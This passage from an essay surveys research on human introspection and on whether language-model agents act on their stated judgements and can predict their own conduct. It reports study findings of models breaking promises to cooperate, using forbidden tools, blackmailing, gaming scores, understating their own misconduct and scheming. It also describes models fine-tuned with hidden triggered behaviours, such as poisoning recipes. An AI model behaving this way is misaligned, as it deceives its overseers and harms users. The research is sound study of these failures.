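Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes people supposedly could not report, and that some of their statistical tests were inappropriate. When the critics reanalysed the job application study, they found clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them.

The study's method could have affected its results. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the study measured the "real effect" of the coffee as the difference between the average ratings of women who read about it and women who didn't. A woman who was unusually forgiving about the coffee, and correctly said so, would count as wrong if other readers minded it. Each correlation also rests on only five factors. With so few, a correlation has to be about 0.88 before researchers would normally rule out chance, so figures such as 0.14 and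 −0.31 are compatible with anything from poor to fairly good self-knowledge.

Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), object that experimenters often ask people about the wrong thing. They think that to test awareness fairly, researchers should ask promptly about what actually drove the decision, using questions sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson themselves suspected that shoppers had looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. A shopper who preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last would end up choosing one on the right without caring about position. If she denied that position had influenced her, she would be correct about her own rule, even though the rule made position matter.

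I think this objection weakens the conclusion but doesn't refute it. The shopper's denial might be accurate, but if she praised the knit of her chosen pair, she still gave as her reason a quality that all four pairs shared. Nobody reported a rule of preferring whatever came last, either. The objection does show that a choice can have causes at several levels, and that a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

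### Comparing stated weights with real choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to address several of these problems at once. They asked each participant to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. Because each person made so many choices, the researchers could estimate what had influenced that person instead of relying on group averages.

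The standard model of such a choice gives each attribute *i* a weight *w* and each option a score *x* on that attribute, then adds up the products:

$$V = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The person takes the option with the higher value *V*. In an invented example, a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen. *V* is 0.715 for A and 0.575 for B, so the renter takes A.

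People often simplify this calculation. Some look only at the attribute that matters most to them. Others weight every attribute they care about equally, which gives A a value of 1.1 and B 1.5, so the renter takes B. Others ignore the size of a difference and only note which home is better on each attribute. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full calculation, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. In those earlier studies, someone who truthfully reported a shortcut could therefore have seemed not to know how she had chosen.

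The weights people reported giving to attributes correlated with the weights estimated from their choices, averaging 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding people who had used one attribute and only needed to name it lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% by chance.

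Morris and colleagues then used a stricter version of the observer control. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers a one-line description. These observers saw every choice that a particular participant had made, and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. The participants had no such bonus, but they still did better:

| | People who chose | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
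| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

So people were drawing on more than common knowledge about homes and what an onlooker could infer about their weights from their choices. They may have had some direct awareness of how they were deciding, but they might also have drawn on other private knowledge, such as remembering that they hated a small flat. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since people with more experience of renting or watching films were no more accurate, but they don't rule it out.

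The average correlation in the homes study surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study to 147 decision researchers and asked them to guess the correlation. The mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. The specialists were almost exactly right, however, about how many participants would correctly report their own method.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. A person's confidence in her self-knowledge is therefore a poor reason to believe her account of a choice.

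*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) found an average correlation of only 0.39 between how important parents said each attribute of a school was and the weight estimated from their choices. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.80, which measures how well one person's ratings match that person's weights across all nine attributes. The 0.39 measures, for one attribute at a time, whether the parents who called it more important also gave it more weight. If all parents cared more about safety than sport and said so, each would score well on the measure used for the 0.80, even if nobody could tell from the ratings which parents were unusually keen on sport.

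The study also found that replacing the estimated weights with the ones parents stated would have changed 16% of 2,828 choices. In the other 84%, the same school came out ahead with either set of weights, presumably often because it was clearly better. People's descriptions of their priorities can therefore be imperfect and still predict their choices fairly well.

### When people's reasons are worth believing

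Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own responses accurately when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger hits you, you can say why you dislike him. They also noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report, at least roughly, how they weighed evidence in their professional judgements. They attributed this to training, since someone who has learned a rule for weighing evidence can recite it.

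They expected people to do worse when explaining the effects of order, position, or a comparison with something they had just seen, because these seem too trivial to be reasons. People may also overlook another person's posture or tone of voice, for which they have few words, and the absence of something, such as a friendly greeting. Delay makes their explanations worse, because people forget what was there and substitute the sort of reason anyone would give.

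Nearly all the conditions in Morris and colleagues' study helped participants answer accurately. A table named each attribute, the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the questions came soon after the choices. The answers also concerned things people generally regard as good reasons for choosing a home. The researchers warn that people may know less about influences nobody has listed for them.

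These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, because the two sets of experiments mostly concerned different influences. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the homes and of the attributes, but their questions about weights didn't cover order. A clerk who has compared dozens of suppliers may correctly say that she cares about price twice as much as delivery, yet not know that she favours whichever supplier she sees first. So "because it was cheaper" is probably a good explanation of her choice when one offer is much cheaper, but a doubtful one when two offers are nearly equal.

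Choices about people may be even harder to explain. Morris and colleagues point out that someone may prefer not to know about their own social bias, or may know about it and not want to admit it. An employer who rejects an applicant because of his accent could do either, and will usually have a respectable reason to give, such as a gap in the applicant's experience.

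## Do language-model agents act on the judgements they state while working?

Language-model agents sometimes don't act on the assessments they state. This happens even though an agent often writes its assessment before acting, when it can still influence the action, whereas a clerk usually explains an order after placing it. Researchers call it a knowing-doing gap when an agent states a correct judgement but doesn't take the action that judgement calls for. Experiments differ in what they count as knowing, and some of the reported gaps don't involve a judgement about what to do.

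### Finding the best button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between stated judgement and action with a multi-armed bandit problem. The prompt describes a room with coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own average. The model isn't told these averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. If it always presses the button that has given the best rewards so far, it may never find a better one.

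A standard procedure called upper confidence bound, or UCB, deals with this by giving each button a bonus for being unfamiliar. In its usual form, a button's score is

$$U = \bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where *r̄* is the button's average payment so far, *n* the number of times the player has pressed it and *t* the total number of presses. In the paper's sample prompt, green has paid 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5. Red has the highest score of these four, at about 2.29. But the player has never pressed yellow, so its bonus has no limit and the procedure says to press yellow next.

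The researchers told Google's Gemma2 27B to write out the UCB procedure, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it calculated to have the highest score really did. They classed each press as optimal if the model chose the button with the highest actual score, or greedy if it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. In the example, yellow is optimal and red is greedy.

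The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, the model followed it and made the optimal choice in only 21% of cases. It made the greedy choice in 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction).

By these definitions, a greedy press can differ from the optimal one only while some button remains untried, because once the player has tried them all, the best button overall is also the best one tried. So the result mainly reflects the model's tendency to avoid new buttons. This tendency alone can produce a long run of errors, because yellow stays the right answer until the model presses it. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it then did almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently use what it had learned about familiar buttons.

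Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding them according to what the buttons paid. After training, both versions earned closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The smaller one also explored more. Before training, it chose the most frequent button in its recent history 70% of the time, even when that button had come up only a few extra times. Training halved this to 35%. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

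The paper describes the training as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but its main results show that the smaller models made better choices afterwards. To show that the models' actions had come to follow their judgements, the researchers would need to count again, after training, how often a model worked out the right button but pressed another.

### Naming the problem and ordering badly

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) gave newer models a longer task, closer to the work of a purchasing agent. Each model managed stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Problems could arise with demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality or the canal route. The agent could not see these problems directly, but a weekly dashboard showed imperfect signs of them. For example, canal traffic fell in the same way at the start of a real closure as in a false alarm.

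Every week the agent had to place an order and write a rationale for it. Sending a unit by sea cost $4 and took three weeks, while sending it by air cost $15 and took one week. Each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

The final bill can't show whether an agent misread the signs or responded to them badly. A comparison with a policy that can see the hidden problems doesn't separate these failures either, since that policy knows things the agent doesn't. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference policy that receives only the agent's own observations. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest option from a short menu. They also ran a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores the warning signs. An agent's skill score places its cost between the two:

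$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

An agent that does no better than the simple rule scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. In one scenario the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so Claude scored 0.26.

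Each of four models played the same 50 scenarios once. A separate language model read the rationales and recorded which problems they named.

| | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

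The models named most problems in the week they began, and the two with negative scores did so slightly faster than the others. Naming problems correctly was therefore a very poor guide to how well a model would handle them. The percentages may overstate how well the models spotted problems, because the measure doesn't penalise false alarms. An agent that reported problems with all six things every week would score 100%.

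Some of the costliest errors were overreactions. When the canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the closure, fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered another 80 units. It was selling about 20 units a week and already had 117 on the way. It was still paying for these decisions after the canal reopened, and it finished with a score of −1.45. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never fixed its rate, though its rationales mentioned the spikes.

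In a scenario with a long port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 failed by not ordering. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It wrote that it had 104 units in transit and that ordering more would only add to "an already oversized pipeline", and it ordered nothing. But those units were stuck behind the congestion it had already diagnosed. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

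This agent did what it said was best. In terms of the practical syllogism, it had the right premise, that the port was blocked, but drew the wrong conclusion about what to order. Deb and Krishnan score an agent's knowledge by its diagnosis of the situation, so an agent can have a large gap on their measure without ever acting against its own view of what to order.

Stock ran out more often in weeks when a model had correctly named a current problem than in troubled weeks when it had named none of them. For Claude the rates were 34% and 19%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages, and a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier, so the difference doesn't show that naming problems did harm.

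The reference policy knows the true probabilities that govern the simulated world, such as how likely a congested port is to stay congested, while the agents get only a description in words. Part of the agents' shortfall in skill scores could therefore come from not knowing how long a problem would last, rather than from a failure to act. But this doesn't easily explain why two models did worse on average than a rule that ignored the warning signs.

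### Estimating beliefs and values from inside the model

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions without relying on what the agent wrote. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move around a nine-by-nine text grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved up, down, left or right.

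The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to predict the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability *q*(*s*) for each state *s* the agent might take itself to be in. To estimate the agent's preferences, the researchers gave every state a value and adjusted the values until the model's moves tended to lead to the higher-valued states. This is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences that would explain observed behaviour.

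The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by making move *a* when another move looks better given its estimated beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a') - \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a)$$

Here *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that move *a* leads to from state *s*. In an invented case, the probes give a 70% chance that the agent takes itself to be in one cell and a 30% chance that it takes itself to be in another, and only two moves are worth considering:

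| | Value if in the first cell (70%) | Value if in the second cell (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.40 |
| Right | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.15 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 1.40 − 1.15 = 0.25. If it moves up, the gap is zero, even if it is really in the second cell and should have gone right. The measure doesn't count mistakes that come only from uncertainty about the situation.

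The researchers compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer immediately. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. The position the probes read from the activations became less precise with reasoning. On this evidence, reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs and preferences without making its beliefs about its position more precise.

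But both estimates are rough. For states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. That is better than guessing among 39 cells, but an error of one cell can put a wall where there is an open path. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the immediate moves and 45.2% of the reasoned ones, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves.

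The difference between the last two figures matters for the main result because Okcu and colleagues inferred separate values for each set of moves, then used those values to judge how consistent the moves were. If the values describe a set of moves poorly, those moves will look inconsistent even if the agent had good reasons for them. Some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore have occurred only because the reasoned moves were easier to model.

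They also found three decisions in which the model tried to walk into a wall. When they asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes all three times. They point out that a direct question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it moved, so these answers don't show that it knew better at the time.

### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move, to find out when it settled on one. They call the point after which its choice never changed the commitment point. In the 1,276 decisions examined this way, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The model's choice changed six times on average before the commitment point.

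In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a clear announcement of the model's choice, the preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. The announcement may therefore have come after the choice, as the nurse's judgement did in Holton's example. These figures don't measure how often the model made the move it announced, because the researchers only counted sentences that named the move it eventually made.

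A commitment point can also be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change at least once more. So it may not have made a final decision by the halfway point.

New factual beliefs rarely explained the changes in preference. The researchers repeatedly asked six factual questions about the grid during the reasoning, such as whether the cell to the left was a wall. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with any of those answers becoming correct or incorrect.

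The written reasoning still strongly influenced the move. When the researchers gave the model reasoning taken from a different decision, it favoured the move that went with that reasoning (60% to 67%) over its original move (13% to 17%). In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when the probability of its eventual move was below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference in under 10% of cases.

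Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers picked a place where a probe could read how decisive the model was, and pushed the activations there towards a particular move. This produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. A probe can therefore find information that gives researchers little control over what the model does.

The researchers wrote the added sentences, so these tests show that a written conclusion can change the agent's action, but not how often the model's own conclusions do. Still, the tests are good evidence that the text has some effect on what the agent does next, at least for this model and task.

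### Promises in a cooperation game

An agent that makes a statement to another agent may also gain by not keeping its word. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the paper's standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets no penalty and the other gets 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

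The players were two copies of the same model. The researchers told them how the previous round had gone, and let each apologise and send a message of up to 30 words. Both then saw the messages and chose their next move in response to a separate prompt. This is how often a player that had apologised went on to cooperate:

| | After it alone had defected | After both had defected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% |
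| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% |

An apology helps predict cooperation only if the same model cooperates at a different rate when it doesn't apologise. Claude cooperated 41% and 51% of the time in these two situations when it didn't apologise, and more often when it did. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 94% of the time when it didn't apologise, and less often when it did. Gemini and GPT-5.5 apologised almost every time they had defected, so there are too few cases without an apology to make the comparison.

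In some messages, the models went beyond apologizing and promised or proposed to cooperate. In one exchange, Gemini wrote that it would choose the cooperative option next, and it did. Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round" and then defected. Claude also defected after proposing that both players cooperate. Ufeoshi and colleagues chose these exchanges as illustrations and warn that they don't show how common broken promises are.

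A possible innocent explanation for Claude's exchange is that both players changed their minds after reading each other's messages. Move A was defecting and move B was cooperating. Claude had suggested that both choose B, while its partner had suggested that both choose A. Claude then chose A and its partner chose B, so each did what the other had proposed.

In a second experiment, players could take on part of the other's penalty when they apologised. After a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, Mistral expressed regret and a wish to rebuild trust, but transferred nothing and recommended that both choose A, the option to defect. It then chose A itself in all 30 trials. Its choice matched its recommendation but not its stated wish to rebuild trust. We can't tell whether it misread the game, perhaps by confusing the labels, or was trying to exploit its partner.

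Paying compensation didn't reliably predict cooperation either. After being the only player to defect, GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of 30 trials and cooperated after every payment, while Claude paid in 14 and cooperated after only five of those payments.

### Is any of this akrasia?

These experiments would show akrasia only if an agent judged an available action best and then did something else, while it still held that judgement and could have acted on it. The importer's agent had only diagnosed a problem, and the model that hit walls had only answered a question about the grid, so neither had said which action was best. A player that proposes cooperation and then defects may have changed its mind, or may never have intended to cooperate.

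The bandit player comes closest to acting against its own judgement. It was told to act on its scores, correctly calculated that an untried button had the highest UCB score, and pressed a familiar one instead. But it may not have judged that pressing the untried button was best. Its calculation may be more like Hare's "ought" in inverted commas, which reports what a standard requires without endorsing it. Someone who never agreed with a diet book can correctly work out what it forbids and still eat the cake without any conflict.

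Another explanation is habit learned in training. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the smallest model's tendency to copy frequent actions is a by-product of learning from text. Reinforcement learning weakened this tendency. After a correct calculation, a model could press a button out of habit before judging which one to press, much as hurried people may have pressed the old key out of habit.

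Chance explains less than one might expect. Deb and Krishnan ran their models at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness. In the grid world, the model always made the move it had preferred at the last interruption. Chance may matter more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where most models ran at a temperature of 1 and a single exchange could have gone differently on another run.

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, argues that akrasia, or weakness of will, is the right concept for such failures. He asked 11 models whether scheming (pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others) is the best course of action, all things considered. All of them said no. Yet some of these models had behaved as if they were scheming in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Yang thinks akrasia explains this better than hidden goals do. But a model's general answer in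 one conversation doesn't show what it judged best in another, since someone who condemns lying in general may still judge that a particular lie is best.

Yang also proposes a preliminary "Akrasia Benchmark" of 132 questions with known answers, such as the capital of France. Each question is asked in four separate conditions: plainly, in different words, after a long distraction, and with a "temptation", such as a remark that many people say London. A model makes an akratic slip when it answers the plain question correctly but gives a wrong answer in another condition. Three small models kept at least 98% of their correct answers when the wording changed or a distraction came first. Under temptation, Qwen2.5 7B kept 96–97%, GPT-4o-mini 94–96% and Llama 3.1 8B 83–88%. The drop also appeared at a temperature of zero, so random sampling doesn't explain it.

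The benchmark shows that pressure can change a model's answers. Yang calls his own method coarse and too simple. It also doesn't test for akrasia in the usual sense, which is acting against one's own judgement about what to do, because "Paris" is an answer about geography. A person who says "Paris" and then gives in to "many people say London" might be deferring to others or losing confidence, and in either case need not be acting against a judgement they still hold.

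Philosophers have a separate notion, epistemic akrasia, that fits beliefs better. Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) defines an agent as epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify it. Agolli imagines an agent that inspects some software and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers could exploit it. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, though this one isn't. The agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion.

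Agolli argues that an artificial agent may do better by keeping some conclusions that it calls unjustified. He distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses in deciding which conclusions to keep, and the information available when it assesses its own reasoning. His argument applies if the process that keeps conclusions responds to signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessment can't draw on. The agent may then be able to tell good warnings about its conclusions from bad ones without being able to say so. If it couldn't tell them apart, and most warnings were right, it would do better to defer to them than to ignore them. Arpaly made a similar point about Emily's impulse to leave her doctorate.

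Agolli argues only that this could happen and doesn't claim that the agents in these experiments work that way. The bandit player's actions don't seem wiser than its stated judgements, since it earned less by ignoring untried buttons. But the argument affects how developers should try to close the gap between what an agent knows and what it does. Agolli warns against simply rewarding an agent when its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because it may learn to approve whatever it already believes. Similarly, a bandit player rewarded for pressing the button it had recommended could earn the reward by recommending the familiar one. Schmied and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the models for what the buttons paid.

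## Can a language model say in advance how it will behave?

People can also ask an agent about its conduct before it starts work. Suppose a manager asks a purchasing agent how often it would buy from an unlicensed supplier if a colleague pressured it to, and the agent answers "never". When a colleague does pressure it weeks later, the text the agent works from does not include that answer, whereas it would include an announcement made just before an order.

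A person who says "I won't" may be expressing an intention, which she keeps until the occasion comes. An agent keeps nothing from the exchange unless the software saves its answer and adds it to later prompts, so the manager should treat the agent's "never" as a forecast.

### Asking twelve models about themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such forecasts with behaviour in nine evaluations. Some measured knowledge, discrimination between applicants, or lying under pressure. Others gave a model the chance to game a scoring scheme, use a forbidden tool, break an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or blackmail someone to protect its goal. The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, with and without reasoning.

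Each evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a certain way under several conditions. One evaluation tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one, and its conditions are exam subjects. A model might abandon its correct answer on 40% of law questions and 10% of mathematics questions. The score is the correlation between the model's predicted rates and the measured rates across conditions, so a model must predict where the behaviour is more common to score well. If it predicts the same rate for every condition, it scores zero.

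| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
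| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The last figure isn't comparable to the average correlation between people's intentions and their behaviour, although the two happen to match. The human studies mostly compare people with one another, while these figures come from comparing situations for a single model.

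Showing models the exact questions raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.24, but they predicted their behaviour at least as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Their success is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. The general question serves the same purpose as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study, who guessed what had influenced the readers without seeing the file.

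Seeing its own record also helped a model predict its behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the twelve models, made better predictions from the same records. So the useful information was in the records and available to any competent reader.

A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' averaged answers about themselves (0.35) than with its own answers (0.24). Averaging may explain part of this gap, since the errors of several models tend to cancel out. In a fairer comparison, which used each model's answers separately, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. We would expect a much larger difference if the answers had drawn on self-knowledge.

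The strongest predictor, the average behaviour of other models, involves asking no questions at all. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a standard that self-reports must beat. They use it to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given the noise in the measured rates. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. This share was about 4% for knowledge, because models do poorly on the same subjects, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

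We can learn little from a failure of self-prediction in the first case, because there was almost nothing distinctive to predict. There was plenty in the second case, but models shown the start of each airline conversation scored only 0.11 at predicting their own conduct. Even this result isn't decisive, because the test had just seven conditions and a model that sees only the opening must also guess how a long conversation will develop.

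Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether a model's answers added anything once they took the other models' average into account. Plain self-reports added nothing reliable, but answers based on the exact questions added a little (a correlation of 0.12), which could reflect self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions. The study is therefore consistent with some self-knowledge, but not with much that a manager could use.

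### "I would never do that"

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact questions. In the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they predicted a higher score for themselves.

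The models' self-reports understated their harmful behaviour by 19 points on average, and by 42 points in the test with forbidden tools, so the models weren't simply better behaved than the average agent. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour. But they decided to compare the two ways of asking only after seeing the results, so someone should repeat that comparison.

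A model that understates its misconduct may be unaware of it or reluctant to admit it. To tell which, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model sees a list of behaviours and says only how many it would do. The researchers compare this count with the count for the same list without the sensitive item. The difference gives the rate for that item without the model having to admit to it. The technique found no hidden knowledge of misconduct across six models and four evaluations.

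In the forbidden-tool test, by contrast, models asked directly about themselves almost always denied that they would misuse tools, and their answers had no correlation with their behaviour. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce misuse raised the correlation to 0.21, and asking about AI agents in general raised it to 0.26. The models seem to have withheld some knowledge when asked directly, but that knowledge was about AI agents in general. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

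"Never" was an accurate answer for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which took no harmful action in the blackmail, leaking and lethal-inaction scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar excluded these cases because a model that always behaves the same way leaves no differences to predict. But models that did take harmful actions also predicted rates near zero, so a manager who hears "never" can't tell which kind of model is answering. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 may also have recognised the tests, so their record doesn't establish how they would behave elsewhere.

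Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. In four evaluations suitable for comparing them, the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

Models' descriptions of their own character raise a similar problem. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of traits, such as obedient and rebellious. Proprietary models' self-ratings most resembled people's ratings of well-behaved fictional characters, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. The researchers contrast these self-ratings with known failings. For instance, models that describe themselves as precise also tend to make things up. This contrast is weaker evidence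 than a measured failure rate for each model would be. A model might rightly call itself precise, compared with most people, and still occasionally invent a reference.

### Can training give a model self-knowledge?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that models have special knowledge of themselves. They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own responses in hypothetical scenarios, and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second model did. They concluded that the first model had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

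*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation: differences between the two models, such as in their training data, could explain why one predicts itself better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes research that found models are generally better at predicting models similar to them. A model is most similar to itself, and the researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity explains. A model could therefore predict itself well without any access to its own internal states.

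Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but attributes this to the concepts a model has learned and naturally shares with itself. He doesn't think it shows that models are aware of their own processing.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model must do better than another model with the same external information. One of its tests is to ask a model whether it wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature. The model might infer a high temperature because the sentence rambles, but any other model that read the sentence could do the same. The writer's answers would suggest that it knew something more only if they were more accurate than those readers' answers.

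Later tests have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training helped both, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its answers helped readers predict its other answers more than explanations by outside models did, even stronger ones. Whether such an advantage comes from introspection or from resemblance matters a great deal to anyone who treats the model's account as testimony about what went on inside it, though not to someone who only wants a forecast.

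Blandfort and Pawar also tried training, fine-tuning four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to report the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described their earlier behaviour. This problem doesn't arise when an outsider makes the prediction, but a model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to describe its behaviour and to produce it.

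In an invented case, a model gives way to 30% of challenges, and its developers train it to say so. The training makes it give way to 45%. If they train it again on the new figure, its behaviour may change once more. They need a figure *s* such that

$$b(s) = s$$

where *b*(*s*) is the rate at which the model gives way after they have trained it to report *s*. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Nothing guarantees that repeated training will reach one, so developers have to measure the behaviour again after each round.

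The models also improved only at the kind of prediction they were trained on. Training on rates for whole conditions improved forecasts of such rates, but not forecasts about the exact questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions of single responses, but did not improve the model's descriptions of its general tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model predicts its response to one prompt, the computation that would produce the response can also run while it makes the prediction. No single run of the model computes a rate across hundreds of conversations, so to know that rate, the model would need to have learned it as a fact about itself, much as people learn from experience that they are usually late. This would explain why models forecast their general tendencies poorly despite Binder and colleagues' positive result on single responses.

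### Getting a model to describe what it has learned

Plain questions can miss information that a model contains. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied versions of Qwen3-14B, each fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour. One replied in French whenever a rare string appeared in the prompt. Another added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but not to other recipes. Such models tend to describe themselves as ordinary helpful assistants when asked whether there is anything unusual about them.

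The researchers recorded a model's activations just before it answered prompts from its fine-tuning data, and subtracted its average activations for ordinary prompts. The difference gives a direction that should represent the learned behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to keep the activations shifted in that direction while the model answered general questions about itself. A further constraint kept the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because it might otherwise perform the behaviour instead, for example by answering in French.

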